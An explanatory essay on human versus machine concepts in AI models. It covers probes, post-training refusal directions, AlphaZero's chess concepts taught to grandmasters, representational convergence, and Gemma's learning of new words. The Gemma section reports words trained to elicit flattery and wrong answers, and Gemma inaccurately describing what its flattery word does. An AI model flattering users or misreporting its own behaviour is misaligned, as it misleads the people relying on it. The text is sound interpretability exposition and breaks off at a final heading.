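# Human Concepts and Machine Concepts in AI Models, and How Prompting and Training Mix Them

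## What makes a concept human or machine

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Much of their work concerns concepts such as truth, sentiment, harm or quality, which they look for inside a model or try to make its behaviour follow. They distinguish human concepts, whose values people set, from machine concepts, whose values come from the model's own computation. The same English word often names one of each, and a researcher who confuses the two can measure the wrong thing.

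Suppose a child asks why the sky is blue, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) writes three careful paragraphs about the scattering of light. A teacher gives the answer two points out of five because no child would get through it. The same model, prompted to grade the answer, gives it a four. Whether the four is a mistake depends on what "good answer" means. If it means an answer that serves the child well, the teacher's two is correct and the model's score is two points too high. If it means an answer the model rates as good, the four is correct by definition, and anyone who predicted a two was wrong.

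### Concepts as functions

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) provides a notation for concepts. A concept is a property that a model input x, an output y, or the pair of them can have. The concept function f(x, y) = c gives the concept's value c, which may be a yes or no, a number or a category.

"The answer is under 100 words" is a human concept. Its function returns 1 if the output y has fewer than 100 words and 0 otherwise, regardless of the input x. People wrote the rule, and anyone can apply it without a model. "The model would refuse this request" is a machine concept, because somebody has to run the model to find its value. In general, a concept is a machine concept if some function of the model determines its value for any input or input-output pair. Kim and colleagues' examples range from familiar ones, such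 as a refusal or a high score, to unfamiliar ones, such as "neuron 1383 fires".

One way to tell a human concept from a machine concept is to keep the text the same and swap the model. The text's word count won't change, but the new model may answer a request that the old one refused. The classification depends on the function, so the same phrase can appear in both kinds of concept. "Under 100 words" is a human concept when it describes an answer. "The model would answer this request in under 100 words" describes a request, and its value changes with the model, so it is a machine concept that includes a human rule for counting words. Refusal is similar, since somebody has to decide what counts as refusing. In both cases, the values come from the model, even though people choose which function of it to measure.

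Human concepts don't need a written rule either. The teacher used judgment to give two points, and another teacher might have given three. Without a written rule, "the human concept" means either one particular person's ratings or an average over several people's, and a researcher has to say which.

Some papers define "concept" more narrowly. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, treats a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned. This definition excludes any concept that people cannot describe. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require only a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they explicitly allow for units with no natural human description. Only the wider definition leaves open whether a model has concepts that people lack.

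### Two overlapping sets

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, following a 2022 essay by Kim. H contains the concepts that humans have, M contains the concepts that machines have, and the overlap, H ∩ M, contains those that both have. H − M contains the concepts that only humans have, such as a private joke that never reached any training text. M − H contains the concepts that only machines have, and the paper's example is whatever pattern lay behind the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

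Whether a machine can be said to "have" concepts is disputed. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns bear on what we mean by "having concepts". The function notation avoids most of this dispute because f returns a value whether or not we credit the model with understanding.

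Hewitt and colleagues expect that even where a concept seems to be in both sets, careful inspection would show that the human and machine versions differ. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI described in 2017, a single network unit whose activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of sentences in a standard test set. They would rather write "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

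This expectation rests on the premise that humans and machines conceptualize the world differently, which some evidence supports. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. Clusters of the models' internal vectors for the words matched the human categories well above chance. But people also rate some items as more typical of a category than others, such as a robin as a more typical bird than a bat, and for most of the models the correlation with these ratings was below 0.2. So models can appear to share people's categories while differing on which items are typical of them. The 0.2 figure is for the vectors a model stores for single words, without the context of a sentence, so it reflects only a small part of what a model can do with "bird".

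In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked at behaviour instead. They too treat an interpretation of a concept as a function, which sorts strings into valid and invalid uses. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, the models failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an instance of it, and about as often when asked to edit one. A person who can define a haiku can normally recognise and write one, which is why exams can test people with so few questions.

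The models in that study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so its failure rates shouldn't be treated as current. One of its examples is less dated. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly classified those lines as not rhyming. Its explanation and classification fit the human concept, but its verse did not. A single human word can therefore correspond to several machine concepts, depending on which of the model's functions a researcher examines. This is more awkward than a simple mismatch because "the model's concept of rhyme" may not refer to a single thing.

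Hewitt and colleagues considered whether larger models might close the gap between human and machine concepts on their own, since the overlap has grown quickly and one could extrapolate until it is complete. They gave two replies. First, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and people have no concept that makes sense of this. Second, they argued that systems that outperform people will widen the gap, because people do not yet know how to do what those systems do. Neither reply seems decisive, since training may remove the oddities, and a machine can outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster, as a calculator does.

 

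Neither reply settles the matter. The evidence on convergence between models is also mixed. Barez and colleagues report good evidence that separately trained models arrive at similar computational patterns, but weaker and more fragile evidence that their internal representations converge on one form. Even if models fully converged with each other, that would not show that they converge with people, since two models could share a distinction for which no human has a word.

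*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) defines the sets differently. Its M contains every distinction that one particular model represents and uses, and its H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. H is therefore a subset of M, and a human concept that the model lacks is in neither set. These definitions suit the study of concepts inside one model. Anyone who also wants to teach a model a human concept it lacks needs the overlapping sets, where H − M contains such concepts.

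Their paper also gives a reason to distrust the impression that models are full of familiar concepts. Most methods start from a human label and look for a match in the model, so they mainly find concepts people can already name. It is an open question whether models have many others. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports some small examples called "machine-only synonyms", which are words that seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on a model's behaviour.

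### Who fixes the value, and where the concept came from

The labels "human" and "machine" combine two questions. The first is who or what determines the concept's value now. The second is whether the model arrived at the concept on its own or people shaped it through data, feedback and instructions.

People influence a language model through pretraining, post-training and prompting. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model continues a text but does not reliably act as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant through example dialogues, preferences between answers, and rewards. Both stages change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. A prompt, which is text that a user or developer supplies at the time of use, changes the output by changing the input, without changing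 the weights. Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between human and machine concepts because human categories are prominent regularities in the training text, and post-training then selects behaviour by human instructions and preferences.

Refusal shows how the two questions come apart. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave harmful prompts to several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The base model refused 21% of them and the fully post-trained model 98%. In both cases the model fixes the value, since one has to run it to find out. But most of the refusals in the second case exist because developers trained for them. (Du and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I can't" appeared at its beginning, so here, too, a human rule sits inside the machine concept.)

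They also compared the versions' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each version, they took the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts and treated it as that version's "refusal direction". Removing the post-trained model's own direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction instead left them at 95%. Post-training had evidently done more than strengthen an existing mechanism. For truthfulness, however, a direction computed from the base model separated true from false statements in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own direction did. One model can therefore contain both a concept that comes largely from pretraining and one that post-training has rebuilt.

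Researchers often use probes for this kind of work. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements that people have labelled true or false, records h for each, and fits W and b to the labels.

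High accuracy on new statements shows that the information is present in the activations. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses the information, and the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property. They recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, then removing or swapping the information to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

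A probe mixes human and machine concepts because it is trained to predict people's labels from a model's activations. When its prediction differs from a label, a researcher trying to detect false statements would count that as an error, but one studying what the model represents may have found a case where the model's concept differs from the human one.

The two questions give different answers for different properties:

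| Property | What fixes its value now | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is under 100 words | A rule that people wrote | People |
| A teacher gives the answer two out of five | The teacher's judgment | People |
| A chess program trained only on games against itself picks this move | The program | Mostly its own play, under rules that people invented |
| The model would refuse this harmful request | The model | Largely post-training |
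| The model gives the answer four out of five | The model | Pretraining, post-training and the prompt |

The quality score in the last row is the hardest to classify. It is clearly a machine concept by the first question, because swapping the model can change the score while the answer being scored stays the same. It is mixed by the second. Pretraining text includes reviews and marked essays in which people praise and criticise, and post-training may have rewarded the answers that people preferred. The prompt then sets the scale, and perhaps the criteria. No one can tell from a score of four how much each of these contributed.

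### Choosing by the evaluation

Kim and colleagues wrote that when we prompt a model to score the quality of a response, we are trying to understand the model's notion of good, but that this concept is also partly human because human training and prompting partly determine the output. They conceded that the division between human and machine concepts is "not a perfect categorical separation", and advised researchers to ask instead which kind of evaluation would be more interesting or useful for their purposes.

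The two kinds of evaluation are improvement evaluations, which test whether the model's behaviour has moved closer to a concept that people defined, and learning evaluations, which test whether a person can now predict or use a concept that the model defines.

For the answer about the sky, a developer who wants explanations that children can follow needs the first kind, with teachers' or children's ratings as the key. A developer who uses the model to grade thousands of answers and wants to predict what it will reward needs the second, with the model's own scores as the key. Success at one does not imply success at the other, since someone could predict the model's scores perfectly and still misjudge what children understand.

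The advice covers how to test but leaves the question of origin open. Origin matters when somebody wants to change the score. For example, a developer who finds that the model overrates long answers has to choose between rewriting the prompt and retraining the model, and the choice depends on where the preference for length came from.

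## AlphaZero's chess ideas, learned without human games

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules and a neural network full of random numbers. It never saw a human game, so whatever it learned about where a piece belongs came from the results of its own games. This makes it a better place than a language model to look for concepts that people lack, because a language model learns mostly from human writing.

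The best-known sign that such concepts exist is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which surprised both him and the commentators. It is an awkward example, though, because AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and no one can tell from a single move what idea lay behind it or where else the idea applies. Still, people seem to have learned from AlphaGo. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Marc Lanctot cites a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players have improved thanks to the creative moves of superhuman programs. If so, humans now share some of the concepts that were once in M − H.

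A strong engine shows which move it ranks highest but not why, and language models don't reliably explain why either. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models and found that their explanations often relied on surface observations about the board instead of ideas that apply to other positions. Researchers with access to AlphaZero could examine the network itself.

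Given a position, that network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test whether the network contained concepts that chess players use. The researchers defined each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. One returned 1 if the player to move still had both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers ran positions from 100,000 human games through AlphaZero's network and fitted a separate probe for every concept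 at every layer and at many points in training. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to the untrained network to see what training had added.

The probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network. For most of them, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. After 128,000 steps, the resulting weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between early versions of the program before he had seen the other results. He too concluded that it had learned the value of the pieces before king safety.

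So a program can learn a lot of human chess knowledge without any human games. This is evidence that a self-taught system can share some concepts with people, and it suggests that some human concepts come more from the game than from human ways of thinking.

The match was imperfect. The worst errors of a probe for Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that it scored too favourably for White, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The researchers' explanation is that Stockfish searches further whenever an exchange is under way, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for the moves that follow. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for some of those moves. If so, the probe's "errors" reflect a difference in how the two systems evaluate positions.

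AlphaZero tried every first move early in training and then narrowed its choices, whereas recorded human play began with an overwhelming preference for one first move and broadened over five centuries. AlphaZero's concept of a good reply also depended on the training run. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, experts consider two replies for Black about equally good. Of four networks trained by the same method, two gave one of these replies a probability of around 90%, and two strongly preferred the other.

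Two further findings suggested that AlphaZero had learned something beyond human concepts. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network and then harder again. When the researchers broke the activations into recurring patterns without human labels, most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The researchers' probes could not have explained these patterns, because each probe tested for a concept that people already had.

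### Searching for ideas that human games lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in M − H. Their group shared several members with the earlier one and released a first version of the paper in 2023. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a learner can use to solve a task, and represent it as a vector, or direction, in the space of the network's activations.

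The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, chose different moves. These were positions where the program had learned something late in training. From each position, they took the line of play that the search rated best and a worse line from the same search. They skipped pairs whose two lines scored about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

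Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations at step t of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ the activations at the same step of the worse line, and T the length of the lines. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The constraint requires this value to be at least as high at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, pushes most of them to zero, so the vector uses few of the network's units. A vector of zeros also meets the constraint as written, so in practice something has to exclude it, such as a minimum gap between the two lines' values. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also added worse lines that branched off one or more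 moves later, which made it harder for a meaningless vector to satisfy the constraints.

This procedure yields a vector whether or not there is an idea behind the move, so the researchers spent most of their effort discarding candidates. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. For each candidate, they collected other positions, called prototypes, that met the same constraints. As the "student", they chose an earlier version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which taught it the concept more slowly. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

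The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tried to rebuild each remaining concept vector by combining directions from one set or the other, and kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave less error however many they used. This removed a further 27.1%, leaving fewer than two in every hundred of the original candidates.

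A rank comparison gave some independent evidence that there was something new to find. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions it spans. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, activations from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269, and those from human games had a rank of 7,857. The raw boards had almost the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human ones, so the difference doesn't seem to come from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

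I would be wrong to call a direction an idea, however, and a gap of 5% is modest.

The network had also trained on games like AlphaZero's rather than human ones, so it may draw finer distinctions among the kinds of positions it trained on. The novelty filter has a related weakness, because it shows that an idea is poorly represented in grandmasters' games, as this network encodes them. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in play.

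### Four grandmasters

The stronger test was whether people could learn the surviving concepts. Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles shared a concept.

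In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

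All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. Performance improved on 8 of these, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

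"Solved" means that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so an equally strong alternative would have received no credit. This makes the study a learning evaluation. The difference between learning and improvement evaluations matters less in chess, because AlphaZero's moves also tend to win, and people care about winning. A quality score has no outside check like winning.

The study tested four players on about a dozen puzzles each, so the result is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula, applied to the published counts for the 13 concepts, gives at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than it appears. Luck may also have helped the first player, who solved no puzzles at first and so had the most room to improve.

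The lack of a control group for the grandmasters matters more. The researchers also trained the student network on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The players may therefore have learned something more general, such as to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet or strange one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas. That only partly answers the concern, because even an expert could pick up AlphaZero's general tendencies from a dozen solutions, such as giving up material, without learning any of the specific concepts. This would still be learning from a machine, but it would not show that the vectors correspond to separate ideas.

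The players also did not have to recognise a concept. Kim and colleagues use chess to illustrate a more direct test, in which a person predicts whether "superhuman chess concept 23" applies to a new position. If nobody can query the concept, they suggest measuring whether the player's Elo rating goes up. Testing whether players choose the right move is between these two in directness, since a player can find the move for a reason unrelated to AlphaZero's.

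The concepts are also hard to put into words. The bishop detour and a second puzzle illustrate the same concept, but in the second, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. The researchers concede that the common element is not immediately clear. They avoided having to describe the concepts by teaching them through examples, whereas the Gemma experiments in the next section use a new word for a concept.

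### Where people still come in

AlphaZero's concepts are machine concepts by the previous section's test, and they are about as free of human origins as any concept in current research. But people invented the rules of chess, which set the goal of every plan. Schut and colleagues also decided what would count as a concept, assuming that it is a single direction in the activations, uses few units, and shows up in a sequence of moves. AlphaZero may have ideas that fit none of these assumptions.

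The filters involve human choices too. "Novel" means novel relative to a collection of human games, so the same vector could pass today and fail once grandmasters have adopted the idea. "Teachable" means that an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn the concept from examples. The researchers chose this standard because they wanted concepts that people could use, and it discarded nearly everything. We therefore can't infer much from the 13 concepts that reached the grandmasters about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The standard is also an imperfect guide to human learning because the student, unlike a grandmaster, had the same design as its teacher and had already gone through part of the same training.

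As with refusal, these choices do not turn the concepts into human ones, because the network still fixes their values.

### A chess model trained on human games

A more recent study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), seems to show human concepts disappearing inside a chess program. The program is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. The researchers trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Guessing gives 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test. The researchers conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

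This model, however, did learn from human data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained it on positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the model learned to predict that estimate. Stockfish 16's own network had learned from the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish that used human rules of thumb, so the estimates also drew indirectly on human chess knowledge. Any alien concepts in the model's deeper layers therefore can't be explained by a lack of human data.

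The decline may have a more mundane explanation. The six concepts describe arrangements of pieces, and the early layers are close to the board input. The final layers have to estimate the chance of winning, and once the network has factored a knight outpost into that estimate, it doesn't have to keep the outpost in a form that a simple probe can read. A drop in accuracy shows that the human concept has become harder to extract, but not that a different concept has replaced it.

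The comparison is also between layers of one model, and later layers don't correspond to stronger play. Showing that models lose human concepts as they gain skill requires comparing weaker and stronger models. McGrath and colleagues made that comparison and found that Stockfish's threats became harder to read from AlphaZero's network late in training.

In their other, more telling experiment, Lomasov and colleagues had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places but keeps the rules of movement. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the best method's score fell from 84% to 72%. An outpost is the same thing in both games, so the patterns the probes had found in the model were partly tied to familiar positions.

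### Do human and machine concepts converge?

Lomasov and colleagues expect AI systems to become more alien as they improve. Others expect the opposite. In the boldest version of this view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a single statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis from models to people. If brains share this representation, larger models should match brain data more closely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, even for the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

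The main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each image, Huh and colleagues used an image model to find its ten nearest neighbours and a language model to find the ten nearest neighbours of its caption, then counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap grew as the language models improved. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with larger collections, and the overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 samples to 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

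Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores by chance, partly because they have more layers from which to pick the best match. They shuffled the image-caption pairs to measure this effect and corrected for it. The correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They infer that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

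Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, partly dispute both critiques. They show that the correction can itself remove the trend because of how it handles the best match across layers. They also point out that ten neighbours cover a much shorter distance in a collection of millions, so at least part of the collapse Koepke and colleagues found comes from using a finer test. They think it is still an open question whether overall structure converges.

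All of this compares models with other models. Direct comparisons with people are better evidence about human and machine concepts, and the broadest of them supports convergence. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 psychology experiments on topics such as blame, causes and physical intuition. Larger models reproduced people's average answers better. On text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in those answers, compared with 93% when the researchers used one half of the participants to predict the other. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found a similar trend in ratings of word meaning, except that larger models came no closer to people on emotion or on animacy, the degree to which something seems alive.

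Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that superhuman models are less human-like and found none. But they could check this on only 11 experiments, where the model they examined, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73% and people scored 79%. Since the model did no better than people, we can't tell from this whether models become less human-like when they surpass us.

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked more than 450 people and a range of models to judge 121 mostly new board games before playing them, including who was likely to win. From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, OpenAI's models moved closer to both the mathematically best answers and people's answers. GPT-5 was closer than o3 to the best answers but further from people's. The researchers could instruct o3 to answer more like a perfect player, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to answer like a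 novice. Vision research shows a similar pattern. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that image models became more like primates as they improved, until they reached human accuracy. Since then, the similarity has levelled off on some benchmarks and declined on others.

Matching people's answers doesn't prove that a model shares their concepts either. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that, on puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning, models were much more likely than people to miss the intended idea and solve the task in some other way.

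These results conflict less than they seem to. Where people are already close to the best answer, a model becomes more like them as it improves, as with AlphaZero's piece values. Where people fall short, further improvement makes the model less like them, as with GPT-5's judgments of unfamiliar games. But the people in the GPT-5 study were novices, and experts might have agreed with GPT-5 more than with the novices, in which case the model was becoming less like novices and more like experts. People can also become more like a model. In the grandmaster study, the players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing its solutions.

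## New words taught to Gemma, and what the model says they mean

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people concepts from inside AlphaZero. Researchers working with Gemma, a family of small language models from Google, instead picked concepts that people can already define, such as an answer of exactly one sentence, and taught them to the model as new words. They then asked the model what the words meant.

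### Adding a word to a frozen model

A language model stores a list of numbers, the embedding, for each word in its vocabulary, and reads a text by looking these embeddings up. In their paper on human and machine vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues suggested teaching a model a new word by adding a single embedding. They called this neologism learning, after the term for a newly coined word. In October 2025, Hewitt and colleagues tested it more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B, which has about four billion parameters. The procedure has four steps:

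1. Add a new word to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word, such as "accurate", as a starting point.
2. Freeze every other number in the model.
3. Put the new word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." The name ~short is only a label for the researchers. The model receives the embedding and never sees the letters.
4. Pair each request with a chosen answer, which fits the concept, and a rejected answer of the kind Gemma normally gives. Then adjust the new embedding to make the chosen answers more probable.

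Let x be the request, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. In simplified notation, the training looks for the embedding that minimises the average of this loss:

L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(βr(y⁺))

Here r(y) is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer y has become since training began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales r. The first term shrinks as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The second shrinks as the chosen answer itself becomes more probable. Without the second term, training could shrink the first by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability fell faster.

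Because everything else stays frozen, the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't include the new word. The model learns the word from examples, without a definition, so the word can come to mean any trait that the chosen answers share and the rejected ones lack, even one the researchers didn't intend.

In the first paper, Hewitt and colleagues taught an earlier Gemma model one word for length and another for diversity. The model had never met the length limits in their test, such as "between 600 and 1,000 words", when the prompt told it to "ensure" them. It met them much more often once the new word replaced "ensure". They tested the diversity word with a guessing game about a secret number from 1 to 9. Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of hitting the number, while random guessing gives 69% after ten. With the new word in the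 prompt, its guesses varied far more. (They trained a third word on answers that Gemma itself had scored highly, which the next section takes up.)

### Seven human concepts

The October experiments covered seven concepts. For each one, a stronger language model answered 700 questions three times under an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible", and these became the chosen answers. The researchers then tried the trained word on 100 new questions and measured how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers:

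share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for ~singlesentence averaged 1.2. With ~singlesentence in the request, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, which closes 98% of the gap. The table gives this percentage for each new word, and for the descriptions and synonyms Gemma gave when asked about the word.

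| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

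Six of the seven words closed at least 95% of the gap. The exception was the word for long answers, which raised the average length from 778 words to 1,046, while the training answers averaged 1,512. With ten examples in the prompt and no training, Gemma closed an average of 46% of the gap for five of the concepts, compared with about 100% for the trained words.

People determine the value of some of these concepts more directly than others. Anyone can count sentences, but for flattery, refusal and wrong answers, the researchers wrote a one-line instruction, one model turned it into examples, and another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the results from 1 to 10. So the 103% for flattery means that Gemini judged Gemma's answers to be about as flattering as the examples. The paper reports no ratings by people.

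The effect of the new words also depended on the sentence around them. Five of them averaged 101% in the exact phrasing used for training but 75% across a range of phrasings. Training with more phrasings, including negated ones such as "a not ~flattery answer", raised the average across phrasings to 96%.

A new word doesn't necessarily control a model better than plain English does. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught two words to another small model, Mistral 7B. They compared each word with the written instruction that had produced its training answers. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. If the aim is only to get short or childlike answers, a trained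 word seems hardly worth the trouble. (Its advantage may be greater for the more complex concepts in AxBench, a benchmark that a later section covers.)

### Asking Gemma what the words mean

Gemma could describe some of its new words, although nobody had given it a description of them. For example, it wrote that ~singlesentence responses were "complete, self-contained sentences expressed in exactly one sentence". Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. They asked Gemma for synonyms of a word and, separately, asked it twelve questions about the word, supplying the opening words of each reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the twelve replies into a single instruction, which is the "long description" in the table.

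A model can make up an account of its own behaviour, so the researchers checked these accounts with a plug-in test. They replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or description and measured the answers again. "Give me a statement answer" cut Gemma's answers to 7 sentences, so "statement" captures much of what ~singlesentence does. "Record", another of Gemma's synonyms, had no effect. Most synonyms did poorly, and without "statement" the average for first synonyms falls from 25% to 15%.

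The long descriptions did far better, at 83%, but this figure probably overstates how well Gemma explained its words. When the researchers asked what ~flattery responses were, none of Gemma's three replies mentioned praise, and one described them as robotic and overly formal. But many of its other replies heavily complimented the person asking. Gemini could have inferred from these that the word called for compliments, even when Gemma's explanation was wrong. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the word for overusing "like".

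A description can also pass the test while misrepresenting the concept. The description of the new word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, but the training examples were answers with factual errors or fatal flaws. The description still closed 127% of the gap, more than the new word itself did, because the test measured only how high the replies scored for wrongness, and gibberish scores higher than a plausible mistake.

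The plug-in test also involves no human readers, so a description can pass by changing the model's behaviour even if a person would learn nothing from it. A learning evaluation would show people the description and ask them to predict, for example, which of two answers Gemma would give to a ~flattery request. Hewitt and colleagues report no such test, so it is still unclear how much these descriptions help people understand the model.

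### The "lack" answer

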